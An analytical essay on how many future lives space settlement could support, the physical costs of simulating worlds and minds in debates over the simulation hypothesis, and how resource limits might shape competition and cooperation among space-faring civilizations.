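Philosophers began using such numbers to argue about what people should do now. The best-known example is by Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, who estimated how many lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. Starlight that nobody uses today is gone for good, and an advanced civilization could have used it to run minds. He used three inputs:

- 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way;
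- 10^42 operations per second from the resources of each star, a figure from Bradbury's work on Matrioshka brains;
- 10^17 operations per second for a human brain.

Multiplying the number of stars by the computing power available around each, then dividing by the computing power one mind needs, gives 10^38 minds at a time. If each life lasts a century, 10^38 potential lives are lost for every century of delay. Bostrom puts this at about 10^29 lives per second, though the division gives closer to 3 × 10^28. His more cautious estimate, which assumes no digital minds and ten billion biological people around each star, is still more than ten trillion lives lost per second.

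Bostrom concluded that the probability of settlement matters far more than its speed, although these numbers seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might change the date of settlement by years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, raising the probability of settlement by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding 10 million years of delay, which is 1% of a billion years. Someone who wants the greatest total of good lives should therefore focus on reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

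Counting reachable galaxies leads to a similar result. Ord estimates that one part in five billion of them becomes unreachable each year, so a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival would make up for about 50 million years of delay.

The argument depends on treating future lives as equal in value to present ones. With a discount rate of 1% a year, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival would be worth only about one year of delay. Bostrom also considers a "person-affecting" view, on which only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. On that view, extinction is bad because it would cut billions of lives short by about 40 years each on average, a terrible loss but one comparable to the harm done by poverty or disease. If people now alive have some chance of living to benefit from space settlement, then on this view they have a reason to want progress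 to be fast as well as safe.

According to an encyclopedia entry called *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually use Bostrom's title for what humanity would lose if it never settled space or did so badly, whereas Bostrom used it for the loss caused by delay.

### Estimates of the whole future

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated how many people to expect, whereas Bostrom calculated how many could live. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, and 11 billion people live in each century, there will be about 100 trillion future lives. For the whole solar system, Newberry scales up the Earth's population by the ratio of the Sun's output to the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This gives 2 × 10^19 biological people at a time and about 10^27 over the 2.5 billion years that he expects such a civilization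 to last.

For digital people, he assumes that 1% of the available light powers minds at about 20 W each. The table rounds his results to powers of ten.

| Region settled | Digital lives per century | Total digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| The solar system | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| The Milky Way | 10^34 | 10^45 |
| All reachable galaxies | 10^44 | 10^54 |

Bostrom's later estimate for the reachable universe, at least 10^58 digital lives, is higher mainly because his machines work near the Landauer limit.

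Newberry calls his report a working draft, and some of its arithmetic is wrong. He gives the Milky Way's capacity as 10^25 biological people, but 2 × 10^19 people around each of 10^11 stars would make about 10^30. His headline estimate, an expected 10^30 lives, is also hard to reconcile with the table. An expected number weights each scenario by its probability, so even a one in 10^24 chance of settling every reachable galaxy would contribute 10^30 digital lives by itself.

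Newberry also calculates the expected number of lives for an extremely sceptical reader, who gives settlement beyond the solar system no chance and settlement within it one chance in 10,000. This reader also expects only a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital people. Newberry reports 10^28 expected lives, but multiplying these inputs gives only about 10^23. That is still nearly a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived, and almost all of it comes from the small chance of settling the solar system. Expected totals like this depend mostly on the probability given to the largest scenario considered possible.

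### The argument from large numbers

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the size of the future to defend strong longtermism, the view that the value of what we do now depends mainly on its effects in the far future, for example more than a century from now. Their argument works even with fairly low estimates of the number of future lives. Suppose that spending a million dollars on pandemic prevention lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, the money saves 100,000 lives in expectation, at $10 each, which few charities that help people today could match.

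Some ethical objections to this argument do not depend on how many people the future could hold. For example, if creating a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself, then creating 10^54 of them has no value either. But an objection that only discounts the value of future people has to discount it enormously to make a difference. A thousandfold discount would raise the cost per life in the example to $10,000, but would barely affect an argument that used Newberry's larger totals.

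**Risk in later centuries.** The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such calculations confuse the risk of extinction in one century with the total risk across all centuries. Preventing a pandemic now makes humanity more likely to survive this century, but every later century will bring its own risks. To have even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average extinction risk below about one in two million per century.

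Present estimates of existential risk are much higher. Newberry cites Ord's figure of about 17% over the next hundred years. If every century were that dangerous, humanity would survive about five more on average. At 11 billion lives per century, the expected future would hold 55 billion lives rather than 100 trillion. An extra percentage point of survival this century would be worth about six years of delay rather than 10 million.

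Defenders of longtermism reply that the present may be unusually dangerous and that later centuries could be much safer. Even a 1% chance that the risk soon falls to one in a million per century would raise the expected future to about 10,000 centuries. This restores much of the argument but makes it depend on a risk 170,000 times lower than Ord's estimate. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but less so against a war between settlements or a hostile AI, either of which could spread as far as the settlers did.

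A brain-equivalent is a measure of computing, and a machine could match a brain on that measure without being conscious. Shiller avoids this problem by defining digital minds through observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and he leaves open whether such systems would have experiences. He notes that, on most mainstream theories, present AI systems either can't be harmed or benefited, or can be only in some non-obvious way. Some philosophers think that a system with strong desires but no experiences might matter morally, though others dispute this.

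One response is to multiply the number of digital minds by the probability that they would be conscious. A 1% probability would reduce 10^38 lives to 10^36, which is still enormous. But the doubt applies to all the minds at once, so 10^36 is a weighted average of a future with 10^38 conscious beings and one with none. Filling a galaxy with machines that feel nothing would be worse than postponing the choice, if living people could have used the energy. The longtermist argument also doesn't require digital minds, since Bostrom's cautious estimate counts only biological people and still puts the loss at over ten trillion potential lives per second of delay.

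Thorstad also objects that estimates of the future's size often assume the population will grow to fill the available space. Newberry makes this assumption for space settlement when he treats the solar system's capacity as its average population. Recent history gives the assumption little support, because birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer.

Digital minds might behave differently, because copying a program takes far less time and effort than raising a child, but somebody still has to want the copies. Shiller estimates future numbers from both the supply of chips and the uses people might have for digital minds. He finds that hundreds of millions could exist by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though these figures could be off by several orders of magnitude. In his median case, most are companions, assistants and game characters, so their number depends on how many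 people want them. Most of these uses would probably have enough computing power. Much larger numbers are possible if AI systems replace office workers or take part in simulations, since neither use depends as closely on the number of humans.

Sharma reaches a similar conclusion about present capacity, which is already far greater than the amount of machine thinking that people use.

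## Whether worlds and ancestors could be simulated

A civilization able to run trillions of digital minds could use some of them to re-create its own past. The computation required depends on how much detail it tries to reproduce. It could simulate all the physics in a region such as the Earth down to the smallest scale, simulate the physics only as finely as experiments can probe, or simulate only people's minds and what they notice.

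| What the simulation contains | Bits it tracks | Energy to erase them once, at 2.7 K | Energy per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observable universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10^124 | 9 × 10^101 J | 2 × 10^145 J |
| The Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.6 × 10^52 J | 5 × 10^95 J |
| The Earth at the scale experiments can probe | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 J | 10^60 J |
| Eight billion human minds | – | – | 2 × 10^6 J |

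The bits and energies in the first three rows come from *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025). The last column assumes that the simulation erases every bit at every step, and that a step lasts as long as light takes to cross the smallest distance in the simulation, which is Vazza's rule for the coarse Earth. The row for minds uses 10^16 FLOP/s per brain and 1,000 erasures per FLOP. Simulating the minds takes over 53 orders of magnitude less energy than simulating the coarse Earth.

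### The cost of every human mind

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimated how many operations it would take to simulate the whole mental history of humanity, which he calls an ancestor-simulation. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain, and got 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The product is actually about ten times larger, 10^34 to 10^37. He compared his estimate with Bradbury's rough figure of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. By the corrected estimate, such a computer could simulate humanity's whole mental history at least about 70,000 times every second.

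A solid planet the size of Earth, at 300 K, could radiate only the heat from 8 × 10^37 erasures per second. At 1,000 erasures per operation, simulating one history would take up to three minutes. At the efficiency of 2026 chips, it would take between 18 hours and two years. Even two years is short for a civilization that might last millions of years.

Bostrom's comparison is about the amount of computation, since no single history could finish in a second. The computer would have to simulate 190,000 years in that time, so a nerve signal that takes a millisecond in a brain would have to be simulated in the time light takes to travel 50 nanometres, which is less than a millionth of a nanosecond. At a million times human speed, one history would take about ten weeks, and the computer could run a great many at once.

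The estimate covers almost nothing except brains. Bostrom argues that the simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, use compressed descriptions of distant stars, and fill in microscopic details only when someone looked through a microscope. If someone noticed an error, the simulators could edit that person's memory or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation. He makes an exception for devices such as computers, which depend on unobserved microscopic events but produce results that people can check. The simulation may have to track these devices continuously, down to single logic elements.

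Bostrom remarks in a note that simulating computers might one day take more computation than simulating brains. Simulating the brains of all living people would take 8 × 10^25 FLOP/s, at 10^16 per brain, while today's AI hardware performs at most about 10^22. If the simulators only had to reproduce the results of the hardware's arithmetic, AI hardware would have to grow about 8,000-fold before it took as much computation to simulate as the brains. An eightfold increase would be enough if they had to track every transistor, at around 1,000 switchings per FLOP.

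### What Bostrom's argument needs from physics

Bostrom used the estimate in an argument about whether we are simulated ourselves. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

f_sim = f_P × f_I × n / (f_P × f_I × n + 1)

where f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our level that go on to reach technological maturity, f_I is the fraction of those that want to run ancestor-simulations, and n is the average number that each interested civilization runs. If n is enormous, then f_P is close to zero, f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to one. In words, almost no civilization like ours matures, almost no mature civilization runs such simulations, or almost everyone like us is simulated. Bostrom does not claim to know which, and suggests dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three.

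The argument doesn't depend on an accurate estimate of how much computation a simulated history takes. If f_P and f_I were both 1%, half of all people would be simulated at n = 10,000, and 99% would be at n = 1 million or so. A computer performing 10^42 operations per second could run at least two trillion histories a year, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a million without changing the result.

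Physics only sets an upper limit on n. A civilization that could run trillions of histories might run none, and Bostrom's second possibility allows for that. He also assumes that a computer reproducing the brain's activity in enough detail, such as at the level of single synapses, would be conscious. If that is wrong, such simulations contain no people, however many a civilization could run.

### Vazza's three cases

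Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, asks whether anyone in a universe like ours could simulate it. He uses the Bekenstein bound, the most information that a region with a given size and energy can hold, and multiplies that number of bits by the Landauer limit at 2.7 K. Simulating the observable universe in full would take about 10^30 times all the energy in it. Simulating the Earth in full would take the rest energy of about 140,000 Suns, and Vazza assumes that each further time step would take about as much energy again.

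For a coarser simulation of Earth, he had to choose the smallest distance that matters, so he looked for the finest scale that experiments have probed throughout the planet. A particle with energy E has a wavelength of hc/E, so higher-energy particles can probe shorter distances.

- The Large Hadron Collider reaches about 10^-18 m, but only inside a 27-kilometre ring.
- The most energetic cosmic rays reach about 10^-26 m, but they stop in the atmosphere.
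- Neutrinos with energies of up to 10^17 electronvolts reach 1.2 × 10^-23 m, and they can pass through the whole Earth.

Vazza therefore takes the neutrino's wavelength as the coarsest allowable resolution. He multiplies the Earth's 9.8 × 10^74 bits by the square of the ratio of the Planck length, the smallest scale in present physics, to this wavelength, and gets 1.65 × 10^51 bits.

Erasing that many bits at 2.7 K takes 4.3 × 10^28 J. The Sun gives off that much energy in 113 seconds, so an advanced civilization could easily supply it. Vazza's case against the coarse Earth therefore depends on the number of time steps. Light crosses 1.2 × 10^-23 m in 4.1 × 10^-32 s, so one simulated second takes 2.4 × 10^31 steps.

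Vazza chose as the computer the smallest black hole that could store the bits, which has the mass of an asteroid about 90 km across and a radius of 1.3 nanometres. By Lloyd's formula for black-hole computers, it could update each bit between 8 × 10^15 and 5.6 × 10^17 times per second, depending on its temperature. One simulated second would take between 1.3 million and 100 million years to compute. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but his figure in seconds converts to 1.3 million years.) Running the simulation in real time would take 10^66 to 10^68 W, whereas all the starlight in the reachable universe comes to 4 × 10^46 W.

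### How far the calculation holds

The Earth holds far less information than the Bekenstein bound allows. It has about 1.3 × 10^50 atoms. Ordinary solid matter has an entropy of a few bits per atom, about five for iron at room temperature, and the Earth's hot interior has more. The Earth's entropy is therefore around 10^51 bits, a trillion trillion times less than the figure for full detail. Vazza's coarse figure of 12 bits per atom is about right, although he derived it from neutrinos. He acknowledges that describing how a system evolves may take fewer bits than the bound allows. In earlier work, he found that about 10^17 bits or fewer could describe the large-scale pattern of galaxies in the observable universe. But he thinks it implausible that his totals could fall by several orders of magnitude.

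A simulation also does not have to erase every bit at every step. Vazza mentions reversible computing in a footnote but says that error correction and some logical operations, such as AND, make erasure unavoidable. Toffoli gates can compute AND without erasing anything, and error correction has to erase only the records of the errors. Cannon (2025), in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, also objects that reversible computing might let error correction use much less energy. The error rate would still have to be extraordinarily low, because a computer running the coarse Earth in real time on the Sun's output could erase at most one bit in every 3 × 10^33 updates.

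Choosing the smallest possible black hole also limits how fast the simulation can run. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a machine's maximum rate of computing grows with its energy, and so with its mass. Real-time simulation takes 4 × 10^82 updates per second, which Lloyd's limit allows for a mass of about 37 Suns, and reversible updates would not use that energy up. But a machine with that mass would collapse into a black hole if its radius were below 110 km. Even at that size, light would take about 10^11 time steps to travel from one bit to the next, so a faithful grid at this resolution could not run in real time, because neighbouring cells could not affect each other at every step.

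It is much less clear why anyone would need such a grid. Physicists model neutrino detectors, which record flashes of light, by following one particle along its path and choosing at random whether it interacts, without dividing the whole planet into cells smaller than the particle's wavelength. Vazza considers steps of 10^-20 s instead, close to the shortest interval anyone has measured. At his computing speeds, each simulated second would take between three minutes and three and a half hours. He estimates the power at 10^37 to 10^40 W, but this is too low on his own assumptions, because erasing every bit 10^20 times a second would require 4 × 10^48 W even at 2.7 K.

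Simulating a whole planet would take too much energy even if the simulation ignored neutrinos. Suppose it followed the Earth's atoms in steps of a femtosecond (10^-15 s), using 1,000 FLOP per atom per step. Each simulated second would need about 10^68 FLOP. If each FLOP erased 1,000 bits at 2.7 K, that would take roughly 80 times the energy that all reachable stars give off in a second. Vazza is therefore right that nobody in a universe like ours could simulate a whole planet at this level of detail in real time with hardware that erases bits.

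### Simulating experience instead of a planet

In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) says that critiques like Vazza's "miss the point" because they assume a complete simulation. His argument requires only that the world look real to the people inside it. Some computer games already create landscapes only when a player arrives, and he expects superintelligent AI to take such methods much further. He adds that even if complete simulations were possible, simulators could run a far larger number of simplified ones with the same amount of computation, so a simulated person would probably be in a simplified one.

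The physicist Silas Beane and colleagues suggested that if space were a cubic grid, the most energetic cosmic rays might arrive from some directions more often than others. Existing data limit the spacing of any such grid to less than about 10^-27 m. Bostrom similarly replies that simulators would be unlikely to use a uniform grid across the universe, because it would waste so much computing.

Edge and Brown (2026), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, a commentary with the same title as the paper it answers, also object to the kind of simulation Vazza considers. In their essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they accept that his three conclusions are probably correct, but for a kind of simulation that Bostrom never proposed. They say Vazza deals with experience-only simulations in a single paragraph, where he argues that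 once several people share a consistent world and do experiments in it, simulating their experiences would soon take as much computing as simulating a whole planet. Edge and Brown call this an assertion, since a simulator could wait to work out each result until somebody looks.

Vazza (2026) replied on social media that he stood by his conclusion. He described a clash of scholarly cultures and said he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test. He could find no way to test versions with only one real observer, or versions where the computer is in a universe with different laws. His paper did explore different physical constants, using a million randomly generated imaginary universes. In some of them, a low-resolution simulation of Earth could run in real time on modest power, but their constants differed from ours by orders of magnitude.

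Cannon's other objections are weaker. He says Vazza considers only natural sources of energy, such as supernovae, and ignores Dyson spheres. But a Dyson sphere around the Sun would supply 4 × 10^26 W, while the supernovae in Vazza's comparison reach about 10^45 W. Cannon also calls our own world a proof of concept, because something evidently has the energy to run it. But the existence of our world doesn't show that a computer can produce one like it.

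The claim that experience takes little computing is also open to challenge. Bostrom's 2003 paper treats sensory input as a negligible addition, because human senses take in only about 10^8 bits per second. Edge and Brown's essay cites research suggesting that people perceive and decide at just 10 bits per second. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, argue that such numbers measure the size of the answer rather than the work needed to find it. If the size of the answer determined the work, they write, chess would be easy to solve because a game has only three possible outcomes.

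A laboratory sample about 2.5 micrometres across contains around 10^12 atoms. Simulating them for one second with the same femtosecond steps would take 10^30 FLOP, more than 10,000 times as much as running eight billion brains. The low estimates for minds therefore depend on simulators inventing convincing instrument readings without computing the underlying physics. Those readings would also have to agree with other experiments and with any technology that people built from the results.

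If the simulators could not fake this and had to run a million such samples continuously for a simulated century, they would need 3 × 10^45 FLOP, hundreds of millions of times Bostrom's high estimate for all human minds. A planet-mass computer running at 10^42 FLOP/s would finish in under an hour. Vazza and Edge and Brown could both be partly right. Simulating consistent experiments can require much more computation than simulating minds, but the amount depends on how much people investigate, not on the volume of the Earth.

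Simulators could save more computation by including fewer people. Bostrom considers simulations of a single mind, in which everyone else is a "shadow-person" simulated in just enough detail to be convincing. He notes that a convincing shadow-person might take nearly as much computation as a real one. Single-mind simulations would have to outnumber complete ancestor-simulations by about 100 billion to one for most simulated people to be in them.

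### Physics that is hard to compute

Some experiments would be hard to simulate on an ordinary computer of any size. A general description of n two-state quantum particles requires 2^n numbers. For 300 particles, this is about 2 × 10^90 numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Special methods avoid the need for the full list for many materials, but not for all.

In 2017 the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin showed that quantum Monte Carlo, a popular family of methods for simulating quantum systems, fails for certain systems related to the quantum Hall effect, an unusual behaviour of electrons in strong magnetic fields. The result covers only these methods, and Bostrom notes that simulators could use quantum computers, so it does not prove that we are not in a simulation, though some news reports treated it as proof. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard assume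 that simulators would use quantum computers. They also note that nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't imitate quantum ones efficiently, though most experts believe they can't.

Quantum computers inside the simulation would be the hardest devices to fake. Simulated people could use one to factor a 2,048-bit number, then check the answer by multiplying. The simulators could find the factors without imitating the quantum machine. With the best known ordinary methods, this takes about 10^34 steps, close to the low estimate for simulating all human minds. A planet-mass computer could do that in a tiny fraction of a second. But other quantum calculations have no known shortcut that would spare the simulators from imitating the machine.

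*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) raises a different objection, which does not depend on resources. It argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can establish, so no computer could simulate our universe. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that such truths limit what anyone can prove about the universe, not what a computer can run. For example, John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that changes by a few simple rules. No algorithm can predict for every starting pattern whether it will die out, yet any laptop can run the rules step by step. The objection would succeed only if getting from one physical state to the next required solving a problem that no algorithm can solve, and nobody has found a physical process that requires this.

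### Simulations within simulations

Simulated people might build computers and run simulations of their own, but the original computer would have to do the computing for every level. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that each level must be less complex than the one above it, because a computer needs at least as many particles as any equally complex world it simulates.

Nested simulations quickly run out of computing capacity. If a civilization with 10^42 operations per second divides them equally among 1,000 simulations, and each simulated civilization does the same, then after five levels each civilization has 10^27 operations per second, enough to run eight billion brains in real time. After six levels it has 10^24, and its simulators would wait 80 years for each simulated year of the same brains, although the people inside would not notice the delay.

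Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, points out that most simulated worlds would be at the lowest level, where nobody has enough computing power to simulate minds. If every world above that level ran 1,000 simulations, 99.9% of all worlds would be at the bottom. The physicist Sean Carroll sees a contradiction here, because the simulation argument assumes that civilizations like ours can simulate minds but concludes that we probably live in a world where nobody can. Kipping replies that people at the bottom could still build detailed simulations without minds and reasonably infer that better simulations were possible.

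Kipping also calculates a probability of just under 50% that we are simulated. He initially gives equal weight to the hypotheses that somebody runs such simulations and that nobody does, then lowers the first very slightly because we have not yet run any ourselves. The result depends almost entirely on those starting weights, and Bostrom's even division among three possibilities would give about a third.

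A stricter limit applies if simulated civilizations grow as powerful as their creators. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard note that when a simulated person uses a planet-sized computer, the simulation must do that computer's work too. A civilization that can run 10^34 ordinary minds for each of its members can therefore run very few people who each use that much computing power. If every simulated operation takes at least k real ones, and all levels are alike, the simulated share of all people must be below 1/k. With ten real operations for each simulated one, fewer than 10% of people would be simulated. Simulations within simulations therefore lower the simulated share, although one might expect them to raise it.

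Simulators could avoid this limit by stopping each simulation before its inhabitants built very powerful computers. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that they might do so to save computing power. He says in the FAQ that most civilizations might then be simulated without running simulations of their own. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) argues that many simulated histories would end around the 21st century, since a simulation of any later period would have to include the simulations run during it. In that case, almost all of a simulator's computing power could go to civilizations at about our stage, and the simulated share could again be close to one.

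David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute disputes the idea that simulations must get weaker at each level. According to the institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), he treats universes as computers and applies a theorem showing that a program can generate and run an exact copy of itself. On this basis, a universe could simulate another that simulates it in return, and infinite chains of simulations involve no contradiction. But the idealised computers in such theorems have unlimited memory and time. In a universe with finite matter and free energy, each level has to be smaller, slower or coarser than the one that runs it.

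## How the limits shape competition for resources

A computing civilization can run short of free energy, matter, room to shed heat, or time. Its hardware and plans determine which runs out first, and that affects what rivals would fight over.

| What runs short | Who notices first | What rivals would contest |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | users of hardware that erases many bits | stars, fuel and the orbits closest to a star |
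| Matter | builders of cold swarms, large memories or slow reversible machines | asteroids, planets and heavy elements |
| Radiator area | users of fast, compact machines | a clear view of cold space |
| Time | anyone with a deadline | head starts, speed and short signal paths |

Energy and matter are often in different places. About 97% of starlight comes from stars brighter than the Sun, by the star counts in Lacki's *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, but bright stars take the most material to surround. A swarm of habitats as heavy per square metre as the walls of a building would weigh about 60 Earths around the Sun, and could weigh as much as the star itself around a red giant. A civilization short of energy would want the brightest stars most, while one short of matter would avoid them.

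Rivals with different shortages can trade. The speed of a slow reversible computer depends on the product of its power and its number of devices, so its owner gains by giving up half its power if doing so more than doubles its number of devices. A civilization with plenty of ordinary chips but too little power would accept that trade. A patient civilization could also let an impatient one use today's starlight while it keeps the matter for when the universe is colder. Two civilizations with the same hardware and plans have less to trade and more reason to fight, because they want the same resources.

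Close to a star, position matters too. Jordan Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post on space governance, points out that one owner can shade another's solar collectors by building nearer the Sun. The shaded owner can then move closer still, until its machines melt or can't shed their heat. Shading would not take all the usable energy, because the outer swarm could still run on the inner one's waste heat, though less efficiently. The outer owner could also limit the inner one's cooling by building a complete shell. If that shell were at 300 K, it would block the cold sky, and nothing inside could shed heat at a lower temperature.

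### Dividing a galaxy or fighting for it

Suppose two rivals can either split a galaxy of 10^11 stars or fight for all of it. A war would destroy 10% of the galaxy's resources and leave the loser with only its home star.

If A wants to run as many minds as possible, its gains rise in proportion to its share. With a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 0.6 × 90% = 54% of the galaxy from a war, so it would refuse an even split. B, with the same aim, can expect 0.4 × 90% = 36%. Any split that gives A between 54% and 64% is therefore better for both than fighting. This range is ten points wide because the war would destroy 10%, and a more destructive war would widen it. But if each side believes it has a 60% chance of winning, both will demand at least 54%, and no split can give both that much.

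Tomasik makes the general case in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals can expect more from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight. He suggests basing each side's share on its chance of winning, which would give A 60% in the example.

Now suppose that A gains less from each additional star. With ten times as much computing, an agent that searches for keys by brute force can crack keys only about three bits longer, so its gains grow as the logarithm of the number of stars it owns. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, one star is worth 0 to this agent, half the galaxy 10.7, and the nine-tenths that survive a war 10.95. It would need a 98% chance of winning to prefer war to an even split. It would accept 300,000 stars, or about one in 330,000, rather than a 50% chance of winning the galaxy. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* applies the same logarithm to money, valuing a rise from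 $100,000 to $200,000 the same as one from $100 million to $200 million.

Agents with diminishing returns to resources are easy to satisfy, but a rival whose gains stay proportional to its resources could exploit that by offering them very little. How common such agents would be is also uncertain. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that diminishing returns may leave advanced AIs with no incentive to settle whole galaxies. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is less confident. Its *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* notes that people might want to collect galaxies like stamps, and that billionaires give away barely a larger share of their wealth than the middle class does. Even if most agents stopped at one star, the few that kept expanding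 could end up with most of the territory.

Gains proportional to resources do not have to lead to conflict. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes hypothetical people who each value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as simulations of happy people in general. Suppose a million such people have equal resources. If they all spend everything on simulations of themselves, each gets 1,000 units of value. If they all spend everything on simulations of happy people in general, each gets a million. An agreement to do this would need enforcement, though, because one person who cheated would get 1,000,999 units.

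### When haste pays

Cosmic expansion puts only about one galaxy in five billion out of reach each year, so a civilization with no rivals loses almost nothing by waiting. Delay matters more when there is a rival, because growth compounds. If two swarms double in size every year, the one that starts five years earlier will have 32 times the power of the other until it runs out of sunlight or material.

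Stone estimates that four years after somebody starts a self-expanding swarm, its collectors would cover about 80 times their original area. A rival starting then would have to invest 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion compared with the first builder's $500 million. He gives about a 20% chance that the first builder could hide its purpose, for example by posing as an asteroid-mining company, though not for long. Commenters on the post raised two good objections. They argued that any faction with self-copying machines would know that a year's delay could be decisive, so none would wait that long. They also argued that most of the technology doesn't exist yet, and that developing it would take a research effort too large to hide.

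Speed of growth matters less in a race to distant stars. *Space races*, a study by Sandberg, shows that a ship leaving d years later will still arrive first if

L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d

where L is the distance, v₁ the speed of the earlier ship and v₂ the speed of the later one. Over a billion light-years, it is worth waiting a year to go faster by just a billionth of the speed of light.

Sandberg also works through a race to a star 200 light-years away. One group has 80% of a solar system's resources and leaves at once at 83% of the speed of light, arriving after 240 years. The other group can reach only 55% of the speed of light and would take more than 360 years. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It wins only if it spends between seven and 40 years gathering resources. The first group can prevent this by claiming the nearby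 stars itself.

If both groups have the same technology and know each other's plans, the richer one wins by sending the same probes faster. The poorer group can concentrate its energy on a few targets, but the richer one can do the same if it finds out, so secrecy becomes valuable. Once dust prevents either side's probes from going any faster, extra resources can only go toward more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets.

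### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a race for unclaimed star systems with no agreement among the colonists. He assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of these systems, so each goes to whoever arrives first. Colonies have different preferences and are free to act on them. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier will all descend from those who advanced fastest, so Hanson can infer their preferences from this selection for speed.

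Each colony builds up resources and then launches probes, which Hanson calls seeds. A longer stay means more seeds, but it delays the next generation. The frontier moves at a speed of

distance per hop / (time at each stop + flight time)

as long as each colony has at least one surviving seed on average.

For example, suppose that one seed in 1,000 survives a hop of 100 light-years at half the speed of light.

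- A colony that leaves after 50 years with 500 seeds will usually have no successor.
- One that waits 100 years and launches 1,000 seeds replaces itself and advances at a third of the speed of light.
- One that waits 200 years and launches 2,000 seeds doubles its numbers with every hop. But it advances at only a quarter of the speed of light, so others will already have taken the systems ahead.

The second strategy wins, and nearly everything its colonies produce goes into seeds that die on the way. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind have inherited the same preferences, so they chase the frontier and build nothing lasting, because projects such as enclosing a star grow too slowly to interest them. Hanson suggests this may explain why a survey of 230 Sun-like stars found none with even 1% of its light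 intercepted by warm matter, even though a colonization wave could have passed this way long ago.

The model omits slower colonists who might follow the first wave and use what it left behind. In a mailing-list exchange that year, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but agreed that finding out would require a model.

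Hanson's result also requires many generations of short hops. Sandberg considers probes that fly directly from one solar system to each of the 10^22 or so stars in the reachable universe. The rest energy of one solar mass could send about 54,000 tonnes to each star at 96% of the speed of light. (Sandberg prints a tenth of this, but his inputs give the larger figure.) Direct flights would involve too few generations for much selection to occur, and the race would use a negligible share of the resources gained.

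### Agreed shares and the waste of conflict

Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they agreed on shares of the resources before leaving and could enforce them, they would have no reason to race to arrive first. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes partial moral agreement combined with trade as the most likely route to a very good future. Tomasik recommends tolerance, democracy, trade and global governance to make such compromises easier.

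War could destroy far more than the 10% assumed above. A defender that can convert matter into energy could burn its own resources rather than surrender them, and the invader would lose whatever it spent on the attack. Sandberg concludes that attacking for resources would be irrational, though an invader with other goals might still attack. The defender's threat is believable because the defender would lose the resources anyway. By contrast, Stone doubts that a superpower left out of space settlement could win half the galaxy by threatening mutual destruction, since its leaders would rather live without the galaxy than die.

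Peace between armed rivals also uses resources. Stone guesses that a star system could hold off an attacker of equal size with a fifth of the attacker's effort. If so, a system that had to be ready for a full attack at any moment would devote up to a fifth of its output to defence. Sandberg worries more about timing, because rivals who fear one another may use up matter now instead of saving it for a colder universe, where it could erase up to 10^30 times as many bits.

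### Ruling across light delay

Any agreement has to hold even when the parties are light-years apart. A government on Earth would learn of a revolt at the nearest star more than four years late, and its response would take at least as long to arrive. By then, a colony whose industry doubled every year would have grown about 360-fold. At 100 light-years, the round trip takes two centuries. Central rule at such distances requires local agents who stay loyal without supervision.

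Digital minds might make that possible. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that a digital person who understood their own code could choose to make certain beliefs or preferences permanent. It also describes probes that carry an AI and build radio telescopes at their destination to receive further instructions. Colonies that shared such fixed values would need less supervision, but every copy would carry any mistake in those values, and corrections would reach the frontier late or never.

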